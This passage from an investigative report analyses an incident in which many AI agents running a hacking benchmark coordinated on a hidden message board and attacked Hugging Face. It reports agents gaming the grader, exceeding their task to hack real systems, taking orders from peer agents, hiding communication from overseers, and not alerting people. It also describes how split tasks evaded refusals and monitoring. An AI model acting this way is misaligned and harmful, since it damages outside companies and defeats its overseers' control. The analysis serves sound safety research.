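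That reliance is a serious weakness because GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. However, they checked many passages themselves and matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their transcripts. Their evidence about who communicated is therefore quite strong, but their counts of what agents were thinking are less certain.

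### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

Most of the agents on the message board had tasks that they probably could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that a model had solved. This may be partly because agents with easier tasks finished and stopped. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board.

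The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat instead. Within hours, they had found a shortcut that gave them the correct flags. But some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained a flag. They spent days trying to learn about this check or get round it, and attacked Hugging Face largely to look for information about it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

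This closely resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, because a belief about the grader drove the agents' behaviour even though the belief was false. It also shows that expecting a benefit can be enough for an agent to take a harmful action, even if the action brings none.

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI model sorted the reasons that appeared in their private reasoning, and an agent could have several:

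| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access or resources that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of them were thinking about their scores, and far fewer mentioned an assignment or a wish to help. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. An agent may also follow others without giving that as its reason, so the table probably understates peer influence.

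### How the agents cooperated

The agents divided up the work, traded expertise and developed rules for claiming a job or asking others to wait. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that began with one of that agent's assignments.

Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little time left and sometimes pressed reluctant ones to keep their promises. One agent worried about wasting its very large remaining budget, but concluded "Sacrifice rational" after deciding that its own chances were probably poor anyway.

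Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that left the useful work to others and focused on their own tasks. Unlike the agents in the permit dilemma, those on the board cooperated readily, and this harmed Hugging Face.

The agents did not always cooperate well. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

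### Doubts that rarely changed the outcome

The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task. In the transcripts they checked for this, the investigators found no agent that concluded the test's designers intended it to hack Hugging Face. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Another agent paused because it decided it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. A second agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no more authority than it did. OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. This resembles the laboratory finding that models give up correct answers when several others agree on a wrong one, but this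 agent gave up an ethical judgment.

Agents could also influence each other toward restraint. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group to consent because the email might amount to manipulation. Another agent objected, and the first dropped the idea. A few agents read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to join. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did.

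Only three to six agents considered telling a person, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would is $0.99^{1200}$, or about 6 in a million. Either the true chance was much lower or the agents' decisions were closely linked, as we might expect from copies of the same model in similar situations. In both cases, adding agents did little to make a warning likely. A clear way to report problems might have helped, but we can't tell from this incident how much.

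### What training contributed

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. Both traits are useful in ordinary work, because a persistent model finishes long tasks and a collaborative one can use a tool that OpenAI provides to split a job among several copies of itself.

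OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found rare cases in which agents without that tool had made their own communication channels. The company believes this behaviour spread from training with the tool, where contacting other agents had helped. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that should have stayed separate, became much more common.

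Training had also rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the limits of the training environment became more frequent during the same run. These trends make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but we can't separate the effects of collaboration training and rewarded cheating from these trends alone. Doing so would require a similar model trained without collaboration.

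Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that the UK AI Security Institute saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 similarly coordinate across separate test runs, though this case seems to have been milder than OpenAI's. Anthropic probably trains its models to work under other agents too. If that training explains both cases, developers know to look for a remedy there. It would be more worrying if models learned to seek one another out simply because doing so helped them complete difficult tasks.

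OpenAI plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and is building training exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Anthropic's scout and "hidden profile" experiments suggest that these exercises could also make agents ignore good advice.

### Warnings that people missed

OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. Agents first left notes for one another during training in May. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of this activity, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a group of agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity took down the shared service. The company rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before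 Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although others in the company had seen it. Groups of agents failed for a similar reason in Anthropic's "hidden profile" simulations. Overseeing many agents also depends on people passing on what they notice.

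OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to these tests. It already used AI monitors to read the private reasoning of many other models, and it estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In preliminary experiments after the incident, a model given the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made in hindsight, but they suggest that the test conditions mattered a great deal and that the same models would have behaved better in ordinary use.

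### Did the group make the agents worse?

Anderson argues that combining safe components often doesn't produce a safe system. On this reading, the message board made the individual agents' failures worse. Agents cited their peers as a reason to continue, and used each other's discoveries to do things that most could not have done alone.

Anderson's clearest example of the general claim is a different incident, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had used Claude for espionage by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to separate agents. Each agent saw only its own piece, so the usual refusals and monitoring failed. However, people designed that system to have this effect, while OpenAI's agents organised themselves.

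A competing explanation is that each agent was already misaligned on its own. Anderson acknowledges that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. On 8 May, four days before the first note to other agents, an agent with a blocked task tried by itself to get round its internet restrictions. The agent that copied the software in training also did so without a group.

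The investigation found that more than 90% of the agents established on the board joined the attack, but this high rate could reflect which agents found the board rather than what they read there. Suppose that 1,200 out of 20,000 agents would attack an outside company for a better score whatever the others did, and that only those agents search hard enough to find the board. Almost every agent on the board would then attack, even if the agents did not affect one another's willingness.

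The messages clearly affected what agents did and when, so selection does not explain everything. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent made a breakthrough and another confirmed it, and the agent that had decided to hold back resumed after reading "GO". The evidence that the group increased what agents could do is therefore strong, but the evidence that it changed what they were willing to do is weaker and rests mostly on individual transcripts.

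The incident does not test whether aligned models stay aligned when combined, because nobody has shown that these models were aligned beforehand. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, including refusals of hacking requests, to measure their full abilities. It has not fully disclosed the research model's training, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose. They also had no access to the model, which OpenAI had locked away. A proper test would give the same tasks to copies of one model with and without a way to communicate, and repeat the comparison with versions saved before and after its alignment training.
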